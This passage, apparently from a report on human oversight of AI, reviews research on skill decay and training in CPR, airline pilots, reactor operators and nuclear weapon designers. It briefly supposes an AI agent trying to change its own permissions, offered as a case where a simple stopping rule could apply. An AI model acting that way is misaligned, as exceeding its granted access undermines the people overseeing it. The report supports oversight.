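*CPR Training for Nurses* reports a longer follow-up, in which nurses' average score for practical skill rose from 19% before training to 93% immediately after it, then fell to 83% at ten weeks and 37% at two years. Their knowledge scores went from 55% to 90%, then to 81% and 64%. After two years the nurses had kept about a quarter of each gain, and their knowledge score was higher mainly because it had started higher. Only 42 of the 112 nurses took the last test, mostly because the others had moved to other hospitals, so the two-year figures may not represent the whole group.

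*First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* found that employees trained in first aid had lost some of their skills within 30 days, possibly to an unacceptable degree, although their certificates lasted two years.

Overall scores do not always fall with time. *The efficacy of BLS training among fifth-year medical students*, a randomised trial published in 2026, found similar total scores in three tests, the last a year after training. But some important skills declined. The proportion of students who failed to put a surgical mask on the patient rose from about 30% to 65%, and the students also got worse at compressing the chest to the correct depth. An overseer might likewise keep a good average while losing the ability to catch one serious kind of error.

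### Short, frequent refreshers

Practice sessions of a few minutes seem to work well if they are frequent enough. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned participants to practise every one, three, six or twelve months. In each session, participants did up to three two-minute rounds on a manikin, with coaching and on-screen feedback. After a year, the researchers tested 167 people against a demanding standard that required at least 90% of compressions to have the correct depth and rate and a full release.

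| Practice interval | Share who met the standard after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

The monthly group did much better with at most six minutes of compressions a month. But it also practiced more in total than the other groups, so the trial does not show that spreading out a fixed amount of practice helps. Even with monthly practice, 42% of the group missed the standard.

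*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* describes a similar result from a Canadian trial of 87 children's health workers. Those who practised at least monthly with live feedback improved within three months and kept the improvement for a year. Those who had only the usual training were no better at compression depth after three months and had become worse at releasing the chest fully.

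Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, randomly assigned 475 nursing students to four CPR sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or a quarter apart. Of these, 396 completed all four. At the start of each session, the students took a test without feedback and needed 75 out of 100 to pass.

| Gap between sessions | Compressions: first test | Compressions: fourth test | Breaths: first test | Breaths: fourth test |
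|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 62 | 90 | 18 | 88 |
| Week | 55 | 88 | 16 | 85 |
| Month | 55 | 83 | 18 | 78 |
| Quarter | 60 | 81 | 23 | 68 |

All of these students already had a CPR certificate, yet every group averaged below the pass mark on the first test. Without their scores from the certification course, it is hard to tell how much they had forgotten and how much they had never learned properly.

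The fourth test seems to favour daily practice, but the daily group had hardly any time to forget. They took the test one day after their previous session, while the quarterly group took it about three months after theirs. The trial therefore shows how quickly people can learn CPR, but it is weak evidence of which schedule makes the skill last. The quarterly result is still encouraging, since those students improved from session to session despite the long gaps.

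It is less clear how far apart refreshers can be once people have learned the skill. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no significant difference between three- and six-month intervals among medical students and suggested that six months may be enough. Overall scores were 96% and 95%, respectively. But the estimates for compression depth were 83% and 75%, with wide margins of error, so the shorter interval may still be better.

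A fixed schedule may also suit some people badly. In *Helping Babies Breathe (HBB) training*, a study of a newborn resuscitation course, 99% of doctors and nurses passed a practical test after training. About half a year later, 81% passed before a refresher and 99% passed after it. Those who failed before the refresher had not waited significantly longer than those who passed. Regular testing could identify the fifth of the staff who needed help, but a fixed schedule could not. In *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, Oermann's team tested a related idea, using software that modelled each student's learning to choose when she should practise next. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (Lee, 2026) lists that trial among those that improved retention.

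### Overlearning, spacing and relearning

*Overlearning* means continuing to practise a task after reaching the required standard. For example, a soldier who can already take a rifle apart correctly may keep practising until he can do it under pressure with little thought. In a 1992 meta-analysis that Tatel cites, Driskell and colleagues found that overlearning improved retention by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of their studies did not report enough detail to show how much overlearning took place. If the benefit is real, it complicates the case for mastery learning, in which trainees move on as soon as they meet the standard, because a trainee who has only just met it will fall below it if the skill fades at all.

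*Spacing* means spreading practice over several sessions instead of doing it all at once, which is called *massed* practice. In Lee's review of 20 CPR studies, people who had spaced training generally retained more than people who had a single session, though several of the studies had a moderate risk of bias. Lee reports that the 2020 trial by Oermann and colleagues found better retention after spaced than massed practice, but this summary is questionable because the students with the shortest gaps between sessions had the highest scores.

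Relearning is usually much faster than learning for the first time. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained over 11 days. Hill tested how fast he could relearn typing after 25 years without practice, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. Tatel reports that people in these early studies usually performed worse just after a break but recovered their skill in less time than they had taken to acquire it.

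How much relearning can help an overseer depends on the job. An operator who must take over a failing plant within a minute has no time to relearn. A software reviewer could refresh her skills by working without AI for a week before a major audit, if someone who knows the correct answers can point out what she missed. If nobody in the organisation has kept the skill, she may not find out that she has lost it.

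### Novices and long-practised experts

Much of this evidence comes from people who had recently learned the skill. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (Vlasblom et al., 2020) reviewed 40 studies published since 2010, 39 on medicine and one on aviation. Competence fell over time in most of them, and the reviewers could reconstruct the course of the decline in 23. Novices who never practised after their first training declined faster than novices who did, and faster than groups with little or mixed experience. The quality of the initial training and the complexity of the task also affected retention. The reviewers called for more research on complex skills outside medicine, where much of the oversight of AI will take place.

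Experts probably stay competent for longer than new trainees, because they have had years of overlearning and start further above the minimum. Suppose a new trainee is half a standard deviation above the pass mark and an expert is three standard deviations above it. If both lose 0.08 standard deviations a month, the trainee falls below the mark after about six months and the expert after about three years. But if decay is exponential, the expert would lose more each month at first because she starts with more skill.

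Years in a profession do not guarantee this kind of margin in every skill it requires. *Knowledge and Skill Retention of In-Service versus Preservice Nursing Professionals* compared working nurses with student nurses after a course in resuscitating children. Both groups' performance had begun to decline within six weeks. The working nurses had better knowledge, but the students had better practical skills at the start and end of the study, perhaps because the working nurses had learned incorrect technique earlier in their careers.

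Tatel also describes experienced people who stopped using particular skills. For example, surgical residents who had spent time in research felt that their technical skill had declined, and their supervisors agreed. Military doctors back from deployment lacked confidence in some procedures. These are mostly opinions, so they don't measure how much skill anyone lost. Airline pilots are a better test because they have long experience of flying and automation has taken over much of their manual practice.

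## Airline pilots: simulator hours and hand-flying under automation

Airline pilots face two of the problems that future overseers of AI are likely to face. They learn much of their job in simulators, and once they qualify, they spend most of each flight monitoring automation. Aviation is also one of the few fields where researchers have measured how much real practice an hour of simulation replaces.

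### Each extra simulator hour saves less

The *transfer effectiveness ratio* is the number of aircraft hours that simulator practice saves, divided by the number of hours spent in the simulator. It equals σ averaged over those simulator hours.

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured the ratio for beginners at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple ground trainer, alongside lessons in a small propeller aircraft. They recorded how many hours the successful students had flown when they passed the final flight check for a private pilot's licence.

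| Trainer hours | Students who passed | Average aircraft hours | Aircraft hours saved | Saved per trainer hour, overall | Saved per additional trainer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Each of the first three trainer hours saved about an hour and 45 minutes in the aircraft, while each of the last four saved about ten minutes. Catalini and colleagues' equation allows for neither the high initial savings nor the later decline, because it caps σ at 1 and holds it constant. A flying school that knew only the 11-hour group's overall ratio of 0.68 might keep adding trainer hours long after they had stopped helping much.

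The last four trainer hours saved 42% as much aircraft time as the four before them, which suggests that σ falls as trainer hours increase. If σ were constant, enough simulation could replace any amount of real work. But if every further block of four hours saved 42% as much as the previous one, no amount of time in this trainer would save more than about eight of the 45 aircraft hours. A modern simulator can teach far more than a 1970s ground trainer, so its limit may be much higher, but it could still have one.

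How much simulation is worthwhile also depends on prices. An hour in the trainer cost $16 with an instructor and an hour in the aircraft cost $22, so a trainer hour paid for itself only if it saved at least 16/22, or 0.73, of an aircraft hour. Povenmire and Roscoe put the break-even point between the fourth and fifth trainer hours. If the aircraft had cost ten times as much as the trainer, saving 0.1 of an aircraft hour would have been enough. An airline can therefore save money by using simulator hours that teach relatively little.

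The exact ratios are uncertain. Only 46 students passed, and the averages leave out those who failed. Instructors also let three control students exceed the course's 50-hour limit. Without those three, each of the first trainer hours would have saved about 1.1 aircraft hours, but excluding them also removes the group's slowest learners. The researchers also calculated the savings using the point when each student's flight-check scores reached a fixed standard. These savings were similar, but the students varied so much that chance could easily explain the differences (p = 0.29).

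Teaching seems to have mattered too. In 1969, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11 aircraft hours, compared with about seven in the later experiment. The trainers were new in 1969, and so were most of the instructors, who presented them with enthusiasm. By the second experiment, the trainers often broke down, and instructors tended to reserve them for days when the weather was too bad to fly. The difference in hours saved could be due to chance, but the change in teaching is a plausible explanation. Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, reviewed 19 such studies covering 56 years and found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use the devices.

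### What simulators may replace

Regulators let simulators replace very little of a beginner's flying and much more of an experienced pilot's training. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires 40 hours for a private licence and normally counts at most 2.5 simulator hours towards them. The full airline transport licence normally requires 1,500 hours, of which at most 100 can come from simulators.

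Pilots who already fly airliners can train entirely in a simulator for a *type rating*, which is permission to fly a new model. This is called *zero flight-time training*. Their first flight in the real aircraft may then have passengers on board, with an instructor in the other pilot's seat.

European rules allow zero flight-time training only for pilots with experience of comparable aircraft. Pilots need at least 500 hours or 100 flights if the simulator belongs to the most realistic class, and 1,500 hours or 250 flights if it belongs to the class below. An airline captain who moves from one jet to another already knows how a heavy aircraft responds to wind and how a busy approach feels, so the simulator has to teach her only what is different about the new jet. Zero flight-time training is therefore poor evidence that simulation could train someone who has never done the work.

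The *multi-crew pilot licence* comes closer to training pilots entirely in simulators. It takes a beginner to the job of airline copilot in at least 240 hours of training, counting both simulated and real flight. But European rules still normally require 12 take-offs and landings in the airliner, and the new copilot then works beside an experienced captain. If a whole profession trained this way, its captains would eventually have to come from people who had started in simulators, though by then they would have spent years on real flights.

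### Hand-flying survives better than navigation and diagnosis

Qualified pilots have a different problem, because automation takes away much of their practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings in a NASA simulator with different amounts of automation.

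The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. Even without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, they seldom strayed far from the assigned course. They controlled speed less reliably and were more than 10 knots off in 15% of the speed assignments during the arrival. With full automation the figure was 8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

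The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their charts, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Nearly all of them could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they made mistakes in keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

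The researchers then introduced instrument faults and secretly switched off the system that normally announces them. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 13 diagnosed the fault. But only 11 checked the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude. Someone overseeing AI could similarly notice something odd in an output and approve it anyway.

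This fits the evidence that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. However, the study had no comparison group of pilots who regularly flew without automation, so it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost. The pilots had also practised the skills they kept more than the ones they lost, which may partly explain the difference. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp, but none practised radio navigation.

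Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots may keep their skills by closely following what the automation is doing, and if so, overseers of AI might keep theirs the same way. But the correlation comes from 16 people, and poor concentration could cause both the wandering and the errors.

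### Recent practice counts for more than total experience

Larger studies have compared pilots who hand-fly often with pilots who don't. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline in a simulator, just after their regular licence check. Each flew an approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Examiners judged the manual flying of 22% of the pilots tolerable but notably weak, although none had failed the check.

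A pilot's total flying hours had no significant correlation with any measure of performance. The number of approaches flown by hand in the past month had a significant correlation of −0.44 with variation in speed, meaning that pilots with more recent manual approaches tended to hold their speed more steadily. This is a moderate relationship, and cause and effect could run the other way, because pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. Ebbatson acknowledges that pilots' attitudes may influence how much they practise.

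Self-selection is less of a problem when pilots' schedules determine how much they practise. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline's short-haul and long-haul fleets. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the same pilots in more detail.

| Group | Average total flying hours | Average landings in the past 30 days |
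|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 14,969 | 3.5 |

In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before landing at Munich in gusty wind and low cloud. Short-haul pilots followed the ideal path more precisely than long-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or years since flight school. At least for this skill, it is risky to treat expertise, in Catalini and colleagues' terms, as a stock that builds up over a long career.

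An important weakness of the comparison is that the short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator, while the long-haul pilots flew one for the larger A340. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, but some of the difference could still come from the aircraft. The airline also hadn't assigned pilots to its fleets at random.

These results are compatible with the finding that hand-flying skills were mostly intact, because the studies set different standards. Casner and colleagues counted large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured small departures from the ideal path. A pilot can fly less precisely than she used to and still be safe on an ordinary day. Judged by a stricter standard, pilots did worse. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation and found that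 they performed below the standard for an airline transport licence.

### Air France 447: a stall at cruising altitude

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet when ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. The readings recovered within about a minute, and the aircraft would have remained stable if the crew had kept roughly the same attitude and engine power. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and *stalled*, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The pilot mostly kept pulling back, when he needed to push the nose down, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes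 after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

French investigators found that neither copilot had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. Airlines usually had pilots practise the approach to a stall at low altitude, where they learned to add power at the first warning and lose as little height as possible. Training seldom continued to a full stall, because simulators of the time did not reliably reproduce how an airliner behaves in one. A crew could therefore do well in every simulator session without ever having faced this situation.

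Pilots could hardly have filled the gap by practising on real flights. An airline can't stall an airliner full of passengers for practice, and aircraft at cruising altitude normally have to use the autopilot so that they can fly closer together safely. Pilots therefore mostly can't use Bainbridge's preferred remedy, a short period of manual control in every shift, while cruising. Simulation is the only realistic way to practise, provided that somebody has thought of the situation and knows how the aircraft would respond.

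Stall training has since changed, in the United States mainly because of another accident in 2009, in which the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo also responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls. Congress ordered better stall training the following year, and in 2013 the FAA issued a training rule that airlines had to follow from 2019. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) lists the additions to airline training, which include stall recovery and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. In 2016 the FAA also set standards for how simulators used for this training must reproduce a full stall.

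Practising a fault doesn't necessarily prepare pilots for it, though. Casner and colleagues also gave their pilots false airspeed readings, and 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but half of the group triggered the warning at least four times before resolving the problem, and one pilot did so 13 times. Those who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. The pilots took this test before the new training became compulsory, so the results can't be used to judge whether the newer exercises work better.

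### Rules that count landings

US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they fly or in an approved simulator. The rule ensures some recent practice but doesn't specify how much of each flight pilots must fly by hand, so a pilot who switches off the autopilot shortly before touchdown gets the same credit as one who hand-flies the whole approach.

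The minimum is also low. At the rates in the European study, long-haul pilots would make roughly seven to ten landings in 90 days, at least twice the US minimum. Yet they flew less precisely than their short-haul colleagues. People can therefore meet a practice minimum and stay qualified after losing some of their skill. Reactor operators also have a minimum, measured in shifts.

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged them to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand in training and on normal flights, but did not require them to. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had no way to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for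 90% of flight time, but it had not checked whether its 2013 alert had led to more manual flying.

The auditors found similar problems with how airlines taught pilots to monitor the automation, the skill closest to overseeing AI. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans they examined specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it beyond listening for the remarks pilots must make aloud at certain points. The 2013 training rule required airlines to train pilots in monitoring but not to evaluate how well each pilot did it.

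Later guidance is more detailed but still leaves most decisions to the airlines. The 2017 alert recommends that pilots at least periodically fly entire departures and arrivals by hand when conditions permit. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. This objection is reasonable because the pilot studies show that recent practice matters but not how much is enough. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), also non-binding, says that every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft manually and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities to practise on normal flights.

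European regulators are more cautious about practice with passengers on board. Hand-flying adds to the crew's workload, and pilots told Ebbatson they felt caught between making mistakes by hand now and losing the skill over time. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, reports that some airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. The agency recommends that airlines carefully assess when manual practice is appropriate and use recorded flight data to monitor its effect on pilots' precision. Following this advice would give each airline some of the evidence that the American auditors found missing, but airlines are not required to do so.

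## Reactor operators and weapon designers: events met only in simulation

Airline pilots land real aircraft every month, so they regularly find out whether their training prepared them for ordinary work. Reactor operators train for accidents that most of them will never see, and American nuclear weapon designers have had no full test of their work since testing stopped in 1992. Both groups have relied on simulated practice for decades, but it is hard to tell how well they would do in a real accident or a full test. An overseer who has to catch a rare and serious AI failure would be in a similar position.

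### Three Mile Island and the simulator that didn't match

A *full-scope simulator* is a working copy of a power station's control room. Operators turn the same switches and follow the same written procedures as in the plant, while a computer model calculates the gauge readings. An instructor can simulate a jammed valve or a pump losing power, and the crew has to work out from the readings what happened.

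Simulators were not always such close copies. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A misleading indicator light made the valve appear closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate. Its *Overview* (1979) reported that the utility had hired the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, to provide part of the training. The supplier's instructors didn't know the exact procedures in use at the plant. Their simulator differed significantly from the real console, and nobody had programmed it to reproduce the conditions the operators faced that day. The training also never covered two systems failing independently, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concentrated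 on single failures when it licensed plants.

A better simulator would have solved only some of these problems. The people who understood the plant best had little contact with the people who taught the operators. The utility tended to treat passing the NRC's exam as proof of good training, and the commission thought the NRC might therefore be "perpetuating a level of mediocrity".

A valve had stuck in the same way in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor also came from Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

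After the accident, the industry set up an institute to share operating experience and raise training standards. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms such as falling pressure, so that operators could protect the core before they knew what had failed. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set requirements for simulator training. The resulting rule took effect in May 1987. It set requirements for both training and operating tests on simulators (Federal Register, 1994).

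### What operators must do to keep their licence

The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987, as amended), require licence applicants to pass a written exam and an operating test, which consists of a walk through the plant and, usually, a session on the simulator. An applicant must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or to the state of its chain reaction. She may make all five on a simulator if it models the plant's most recent load of fuel. So a person can qualify without ever changing the power of a real reactor, although she then joins a crew who have worked on one.

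Keeping the licence takes both real work and simulation. These were the main requirements for power reactors in July 2026:

| Requirement | Amount | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Practice minimum | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Real control room |
| Return after missing the minimum | 40 hours under a licensed operator, including a full plant tour and shift handovers | Real plant |
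| Operating test | Every year | Mostly simulator |
| Retraining programme with a written exam | A new cycle at least every two years | Classroom, plant and simulator |

The shift minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, roughly a ninth of a full-time job. Hours count only if the operator works in a crew position that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties. The rule is therefore stricter than the equivalent for American airline pilots, who can make all their required landings in a simulator. It still measures presence more than skill, since an operator can meet it with 60 uneventful hours. Those hours keep her familiar with the plant in normal operation, and the annual test checks whether she can handle an emergency.

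The standard retraining programme lists 27 manipulations and events. Operators must go through 12 of them every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years. If they can't perform one in the plant, they may use the simulator. One of the events they practise every two years is the failure of an automatic control system that affects the chain reaction.

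A plant may replace the standard list with its own programme if it bases the training on a systematic analysis of the job and the NRC approves. The regulations then require the plant to revise the training based on how trained staff perform at work. This is a sensible way to find out what the simulator failed to teach about routine tasks, but staff have normally never handled a major accident at work, so there is no performance to learn from.

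### Licensed crews vary widely on hard scenarios

Simulators can at least show how different crews handle the same emergency. In the International HRA Empirical Study, researchers at Halden in Norway tested 14 licensed crews on a research simulator. (HRA, or human reliability analysis, estimates how often operators will make mistakes.) In the simulation, a tube had broken in one of the plant's steam generators, and each crew had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it.

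All the crews had passed the tests their licences required. In the easier version, they took between about 10 and 21 minutes. In the harder one, a second fault drew their attention and the radiation readings that normally reveal a broken tube were missing. The fastest crew took about 20 minutes and the slowest about 45, and half missed the researchers' 25-minute limit.

The simulator differed from the crews' own control room, which probably slowed them down. But it was equally unfamiliar in the easier version, where they did much better. A regulator who tested crews only on clearly indicated faults would have learned little about how they would handle the harder version.

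An American study by Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) helps explain what the better crews may be doing. They observed crews in simulated emergencies that the written procedures did not fully cover. Besides following the steps, the crews had to work out for themselves what was happening in the plant and check whether the procedure still suited the situation. An overseer who reviews AI output with a checklist will sometimes need to do the same.

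### Knowledge that designers couldn't write down

Until 1992 the United States regularly tested nuclear weapons underground, and designers could check their predictions against the results of each test. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how they worked, drawing on interviews with them for a 1995 article he wrote with Graham Spinardi.

Designers used large computer programs, called codes, to predict how a weapon would behave. The codes left out some of the physics, so the designers adjusted them to fit the results of past tests. A prediction within 25% of the measured result counted as "pretty good". Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Several models could explain the same test, and a model that looked fine in one situation could be completely wrong in another.

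Designers therefore relied on judgement, meaning a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which small changes in a weapon would matter. One designer tried to write this down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned it by working beside experienced designers, and needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one interviewee's count, the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

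Among weapon designers, certification came mainly from colleagues and from the test site. Younger designers took their computer results to seniors who had seen many tests, and no design went into production without intensive peer review. Designers competed for places on the test schedule, and one at the Livermore laboratory in California estimated that perhaps one proposal in twenty succeeded. A designer therefore had to convince the experts first, and the test then showed whether the designer and the experts were right.

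Much of the designers' work was evaluation, which Gan defines as judging whether something is fit for use. Factories reported parts with a nick or a scratch, and designers had to decide whether the damage mattered, because no manual could list every possible scratch. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system.

Documents alone were evidently a poor substitute for the unwritten knowledge that weapon designers gained from experience. When Livermore opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, its cleared staff could read the older laboratory's documents. Even so, its first three tests were failures or disappointments, and it had no success until 1955. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the first American bomb from a spy, but their leader said they still had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

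There is also evidence on the other side. Livermore's failures came partly from trying something new. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, generally with little help from people who had built a bomb before. MacKenzie also points out that some of the testimony about judgement came from opponents of a test ban, and that designers had jobs to defend. It seems, then, that capable people can rebuild this knowledge without a teacher, but they did so through experiments and eventually full tests, which American designers have lost.

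### Training designers without tests

Before testing stopped, the designers disagreed about whether they could manage without it. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, Livermore argued that nobody could be sure of ageing weapons without testing them. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer and the laboratory's only public dissenter, told Congress that experienced designers' judgement, together with remanufacturing, would be enough.

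Kidder's argument is strongest while the experienced designers are still at the laboratories. Their successors have had to learn from codes, records of old tests and smaller experiments. According to the National Academies, the laboratories still analyze data from before 1992, and they get new data from experiments that stop short of a full nuclear test. The laboratories are also adding more physics to the codes so that the codes depend less on adjustments to match old results.

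A trainee can use an old test as a replayed case by predicting the result, looking up what happened and trying to explain the difference. This is real feedback, but the supply is fixed, and designers have already adjusted their codes to fit earlier tests. A trainee who relies on the code may therefore get the right answer without learning where the code goes wrong.

Smaller experiments provide new answers, but sometimes very slowly. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes one that began in 2017 and took eight years. A new graduate who joined the project could have reached her thirties before seeing the result.

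The laboratory also uses an AI chatbot called Terrier to find relevant records among more than two million documents. Terrier's technical lead says that most of the people who created the laboratory's 80 years of information "are no longer here". The chatbot can find what they wrote, but the designer who abandoned his textbook would presumably say that the most useful parts of their knowledge were never in the files. The head of the laboratory's data division similarly stresses mentorship for lessons that manuals and databases don't contain.

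### Has the designers' competence lasted?

By the mid-2000s, the loss of experienced people was a serious concern. Linton Brooks, who then headed the agency responsible for the weapons, said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to fielding "could all be carried in one bus". Most of them were already eligible to retire.

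*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years among the staff at Los Alamos, reports similar worries. A senior engineer there doubted that younger colleagues could carry out a test if asked. But the paper also calls the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". The laboratories were certifying seven weapon systems every year without tests, and nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal. The paper attributes this confidence to the community's shared identity and purpose as well as its technical knowledge.

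That may well explain why confidence survived, but it gives no reason to think the confidence was justified. A close community could keep trusting its own judgement long after it had started to get worse, particularly if no test ever contradicted it.

Official reviews have been fairly favourable, with conditions. In 1999 a commission under Admiral Henry Chiles warned that the government could have trouble ensuring that the weapons were safe and reliable unless it acted quickly to recruit and keep skilled staff. A National Academies committee concluded in 2012 that the country could maintain its weapons without testing if it provided enough resources and commitment. In 2015 another National Academies committee recommended design competitions in which teams would go as far as building a prototype and testing it without a nuclear explosion. The prototype would never enter service. It was meant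 to exercise skills that maintenance work doesn't use.

Late in 2015, Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, which is meant to exercise all the skills needed to take a weapon from concept to deployment and to pass them on to younger staff. As in Bainbridge's advice on manual control, people do the work partly to remain able to do it. But without a nuclear test, even a full design exercise ends with experts judging other experts' predictions.

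### Faults nobody has imagined

Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, as Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, but this limits training in fewer cases than people tend to assume. Before the valve failed at Three Mile Island, the same failure had happened in Ohio. Someone had more or less imagined the accident, but the trainers hadn't heard about it. Better reporting can deal with faults like that, and it costs much less than a better simulator.

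Unfamiliar combinations of familiar faults are harder to prepare for. Of the 27 items on the operators' list, 21 are faults or emergencies, which makes 210 possible pairs and 1,330 sets of three, more than any crew can rehearse. The usual reply is that crews don't have to rehearse them all, because varied practice teaches people how to diagnose faults in general.

Some evidence supports this reply. The Air Force apprentices trained on Sherlock kept most of their lead over other apprentices on an unfamiliar test station, though they fell behind the veterans there. Airline pilots' practice with puzzling instrument readings didn't noticeably help them with false airspeed readings, but that practice may not have been very varied. Varied practice with good feedback probably helps people with new faults in systems that resemble the ones they know, but no one knows how far that benefit extends to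 very different systems.

The symptom-based procedures partly remove the need for diagnosis. A reactor's fuel needs cooling whatever has failed, so operators can protect the core before they understand the cause. This works because a plant has a few vital signs that everyone agrees on. Some AI systems may allow similar rules, such as stopping any agent that tries to change its own permissions. But a legal brief or a piece of software can be badly wrong even when every obvious sign looks normal.

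The objection is strongest where the simulator is wrong. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a plant's simulator to respond realistically to the conditions it was designed for, and a regulation can hardly require more. Outside those conditions, more practice could do harm by teaching operators the wrong response. Airline stall training had a similar weakness before the Air France 447 accident.

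Designers of the testing era had repeatedly seen real tests contradict their codes' predictions, so they knew from experience how far to trust a simulation. A designer trained since 1992 knows this mostly from records and senior colleagues' stories. An overseer trained entirely on AI-generated cases might have no such experience. Instructors could recreate a little of it by secretly introducing flaws into the simulator and checking whether trainees notice, but they could only plant flaws they had thought of.

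### When the real event doesn't come

No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, but we can infer little about operators' skill from that record. Suppose a very difficult emergency occurs once in every 1,000 years of reactor operation, a rate invented for illustration. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 years in total since 1979, so crews would have faced about four such emergencies in the first 4,000. The chance of no meltdowns would be about 67% if crews let a tenth of these emergencies become meltdowns, and about 14% if they let half. A clean record is therefore about five times as likely with the better crews, which is decent evidence against terrible training but can't separate good training from mediocre training. Safer equipment would also improve the record without making operators more skilled.

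Weapon designers have even less evidence to go on, because nobody can tell from an undetonated weapon whether the people who certified it were right. Reviewers can usefully count staff, read peer reviews and check predictions against smaller experiments, but none of these measures an actual detonation.

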